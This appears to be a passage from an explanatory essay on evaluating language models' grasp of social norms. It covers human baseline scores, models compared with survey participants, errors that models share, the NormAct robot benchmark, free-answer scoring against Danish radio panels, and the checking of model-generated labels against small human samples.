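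The model and the riders must also be asked the same question, because a model that predicts personal views well can predict normative expectations badly. When the riders were paid to match one another, their ratings split 15, 55, 25 and 5, and Model 1's distance from those ratings is 0.50.

### What a human score means

Benchmarks usually publish a human score beside the model's. In the lift example, 60 of the hundred riders approve of the robot's behaviour, so the label is "appropriate", and a rider picked at random matches it 60% of the time. A model that always predicts the majority scores 100%. The riders score lower because the scoring rule counts the other 40 riders' honest opinions as mistakes, so the gap doesn't mean that the model has better manners than they do.

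A human score depends on how divided people are, so EgoNormia's 92.4% partly reflects the removal of disputed questions. It also depends on what people were asked to do. If the model has to predict the majority answer, the fair comparison is with people who are also trying to predict it.

### The models and the 555 scenarios

Strimling and colleagues compared language models with every participant in the American survey of 555 everyday scenarios. They asked each model five times per scenario to estimate the average rating that US respondents would give, from 0 to 9, and took the mean of its answers. They then calculated how far the model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the survey averages:

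| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 participants. Participants could give only whole numbers, so a model that could answer 4.6 had an advantage, but rounding the models' estimates made little difference. All four models tested date from 2025.

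The choice of metric also affects which model looks better. GPT-5's estimates explained 91% of the variation in the average ratings and GPT-4.5's explained 89%, yet GPT-5 had the larger error. It was slightly better at telling which scenarios people find more appropriate, but worse at estimating the ratings themselves. A benchmark that divides acts into acceptable and unacceptable needs those estimates to be accurate, and a correlation would not reveal whether they are too low overall. In the survey of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that four models rated the scenarios as less acceptable than people did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

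One objection is that the participants and the models had different tasks. Participants rated how appropriate they found each act, while the models predicted the average rating. A participant who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus will differ from the average by answering honestly, like the 40 riders in the lift.

Strimling and colleagues reply that ratings mainly report a shared standard, and they cite research on pluralistic ignorance, which shows that people constantly try to infer one another's attitudes. But under pluralistic ignorance, people's own ratings differ from their estimates of the average rating. Even if the reply is right, nobody asked the participants to get close to the average. The researchers themselves suggest giving people and models the same task.

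In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, the same research group asked 320 people to estimate the population's average ratings for the same scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked for an average. The models' advantage is therefore real, although beating the average person is a weaker result than beating all 555 participants in the earlier study.

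We can also express GPT-4.5's advantage as the number of people whose average rating would be about as accurate. Individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about two points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the mean of six people's ratings would miss the survey average by about 0.70 points, almost the same as GPT-4.5's error. The mean of another forty people's ratings would miss it by about 0.36. So GPT-4.5 was better than any one participant but could not replace the whole survey.

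### Errors that models share

When one model overestimated how appropriate people find something, the others tended to do so too. Strimling and colleagues found correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between the errors of each pair of models. Some correlation is inevitable because all the models are compared with the same survey averages, which contain chance errors. By a rough calculation, this accounts for a correlation of only about 0.1.

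For example, all four models overestimated the rating for kissing at the movies by 1.5 to 3 points and underestimated the rating for mumbling there by 2 to 3 points. The researchers suggest that films and books make kissing in cinemas look more acceptable than it is, and that the models treat mumbling as generally bad even though it is the considerate way to talk during a film. These explanations are plausible but untested.

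Shared errors limit how much a designer gains by averaging several models. If n models have errors of the same size and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average is

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

times the error of a single model. The correlations above average about 0.5. Four such models would therefore have 79% of one model's error, compared with 50% if their errors were unrelated. Even a thousand models would still have 71%.

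The follow-up confirmed that averaging models helps little. Individual people made much larger errors than the models did, but their errors differed from one another, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. Combining people with models worked better than using either alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* reports a similar result for responses to headlines designed to elicit bias. Simply averaging several models could make the bias worse, while mixed crowds of people and models were more accurate and less biased.

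### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model can predict people's ratings and still ignore the norm when it controls a robot. NormAct tests for this with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven tasks, such as crossing a road or collecting a parcel where others are queueing. The model receives a first-person image and a goal. In up to three rounds, it chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as walking to an object or speaking to somebody. NormAct scores only the actions, so a model gets no credit for writing that it should be polite.

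The three models that Zhao and colleagues tested reached the goal far more often than they followed the norm (67.4% of trials against 24.7%), and stating the rule raised compliance to 63.8%. Joint success, meaning both in the same trial, rose from 20.3% to 50.6%. The improvement in compliance varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Followed the norm, goal only | Followed the norm, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
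| Staying out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Returning a mop after using it | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Giving way to a person | 38.0% | 97.0% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 32.0% |
| Crossing the road at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 38.7% |

The models could often stay out of the bedroom but almost never did so unprompted. Telling them to use the crosswalk made hardly any difference. They probably knew what a crosswalk is for, but may have failed to locate it in the image or to plan a route across it. A low compliance score can therefore come from poor perception or planning as well as from neglect of the norm.

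The joint score matters because a robot can satisfy some of these norms by doing nothing. In the task about a friend's belongings, for instance, a robot complies as long as it never picks anything up. When the models were told not to interrupt a conversation, they complied in 92.7% of trials but also asked somebody for directions in only 42.7%.

Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different hints to find out what kind of help works. Its compliance was 21.6% without hints. Adding five general norms from the NormBank collection raised it only to 24.5%, while adding a description of the relevant objects and people raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that noticing the relevant evidence in a scene is harder for the model than knowing norms in general. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because some descriptions nearly stated the rule. The bedroom description, for example, included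 an instruction to consider whether to enter.

A more direct test would have the same model rate an act in words and then carry out the task. If it rates walking into the bedroom as inappropriate and then walks in, training it on more norms is unlikely to help. If it rates walking in as fine, it may not have learned the norm, or the people who wrote the test may be wrong about the norm.

NormAct can't rule out the last possibility. Zhao and colleagues chose the norms themselves, writing a template for each task that paired a goal with a norm and gave rules for scoring both. They report no survey of whether people hold these norms. Each scene comes with a sequence of actions that satisfies both scoring rules, so a perfect score is possible, but people might not endorse those actions.

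In four of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini judges parts of what the robot says. To check the scoring, one annotator reviewed 240 outputs from these tasks and agreed with the automatic scorer on 238. This is good evidence that the scorer applies the written criteria correctly. But the annotator used the same criteria, so the agreement could have been just as high if the criteria described a norm that nobody holds.

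Some of the criteria are debatable. In the task about belongings, the robot is thirsty at a friend's house and has to ask for a drink. Under the published rule, picking anything up is a violation, even if the friend has just told the robot to help itself. In the bedroom task, a friend asks for help finding his ball, which is in somebody else's bedroom with the door open. Some people would take the request as permission to go in. Huffman and colleagues paid $3 for eleven ratings, and at that rate a hundred people could judge one violation from each task for about $300.

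### Scoring answers in the model's own words

Robots don't choose from a list of prewritten answers, and such a list can suggest what the test is about. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) let models answer freely. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. One listener, for example, wants to know whether he may ask his wife to take off her headphones when she is with the family. The models received only the dilemma and a question such as "What should I do?", with no sign that it was a test.

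The scoring has two steps. A language model first breaks each answer into separate suggestions and records whether the speaker recommends or discourages each one. Another model then decides which of the tested model's suggestions match the panel's. Two suggestions match if they involve the same actions, people and conditions. From the matches, the researchers calculate two scores:

- *Stated agreement* is the number of matches on which both sides give the same advice, divided by the total number of suggestions from both sides.
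- *Explicit agreement* is the same number divided by the number of all matches, including those where one side recommends what the other discourages.

Suppose the panel makes 8 suggestions about the headphones and a model makes 12. Five of the suggestions match, and the panel and the model agree on four of those. Stated agreement is 4/20 = 0.20, explicit agreement is 4/5 = 0.80, and their average is 0.50.

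The published averages ranged from 0.484 to 0.568. These are not percentages of agreement, because under the published formula two identical lists of 8 suggestions have a stated agreement of 8/16 = 0.50 and an average of only 0.75. Scoring a second panel of Danes against the first would help in interpreting 0.568.

Surprisingly, Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model, came first, while GPT-5 scored 0.521. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that the smaller model gave shorter and vaguer advice. The formula rewards short answers. If the model in the headphone example left out its seven unmatched suggestions, its average would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, although the panel hadn't objected to any of them. That increase is about as large as the gap between Mistral Small and GPT-5, so the ranking may reflect the length of the answers more than their fit with Danish norms.

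Annotators found mistakes in 4.2% of 1,095 matching decisions, but they found at least one problem in 74 of 300 dilemmas that a model had reconstructed from the recordings. The researchers didn't test whether the final scores agree with human judgments of how similar two answers are. Gemma 3, one of the tested models, also did the matching. The reference group is also unusual, because well-known guests on a public broadcast may avoid controversial advice.

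The free-answer format would still be useful for robots. A designer could show a model the crowded lift, ask what the robot should do, and look up the riders' ratings of the act it proposes. This avoids comparing the lengths of two lists. If the model proposes something the survey left out, such as sending the parcel up with a resident, the designer has to ask riders to rate it.

### Language models in place of respondents

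Asking people about every new act is expensive. At $3 for eleven ratings, collecting forty ratings for each of 1,000 scenes would cost about $10,900, while a language model can estimate all 1,000 averages for very little. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* suggests that this might work because a model trained on text from so many people may reproduce the range of their opinions.

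This has some support outside social norms. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* reports that GPT-4's ratings of English words were as good as or better than human annotators' ratings in five of the six datasets that allowed a comparison. For a norm benchmark, a model can sensibly help draft scenes, find ambiguous wording and predict which scenes are close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, so that the designer can spend more of the budget on the borderline scenes.

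Using the model's estimates as ground truth is riskier. On the scale from 0 to 9, survey respondents gave reading in class an average of 7.89, while Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.15 and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated 3.03. If Claude's estimates were the labels, the benchmark would record reading in class as inappropriate. It would then mark Gemini's similar estimate correct and an estimate that matched the survey wrong.

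The errors can also be larger for some groups than for others. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compared 11 models with 100 annotators and found that the models' answers were closer to those of younger people and people with higher incomes. Models also understate the differences between societies.

Asking one model the same question a hundred times doesn't replace surveying a hundred riders, because the model's answers usually vary much less than people's do. It makes more sense to ask the model once what percentage of riders would give each answer, then check its estimates against a survey.

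A designer who has had a model label 1,000 scenes can test the labels on a small human sample:

1. *Draw 100 scenes at random.* Picking the doubtful ones would exaggerate the error rate.
2. *Have forty people from the reference group rate each scene.* This costs about $1,100.
3. *Count the wrong labels.* A label is wrong if the human average is clearly on the other side of the line. If 8 of the 100 are wrong, the error rate for all 1,000 is probably between 4% and 15%. Even if none are, it could still be about 3%.
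4. *Score the tested models against both sets of labels.* Suppose a model scores 94% against the machine labels and 88% against the human ones. It must have repeated seven of the labelling model's eight mistakes.
5. *Look for a pattern in the mistakes.* If most of them concern how close the robot stands, people should label all the scenes about distance.

Averaging people's ratings with a model's could also make a small survey more accurate. The mean of six people's ratings was about as accurate as GPT-4.5. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two would be about as accurate as asking twelve people. But half of GPT-4.5's error would remain in each label, which would still favour any tested model that makes the same mistakes. If a few scenes decide which model ranks first, the labels should come only from people.
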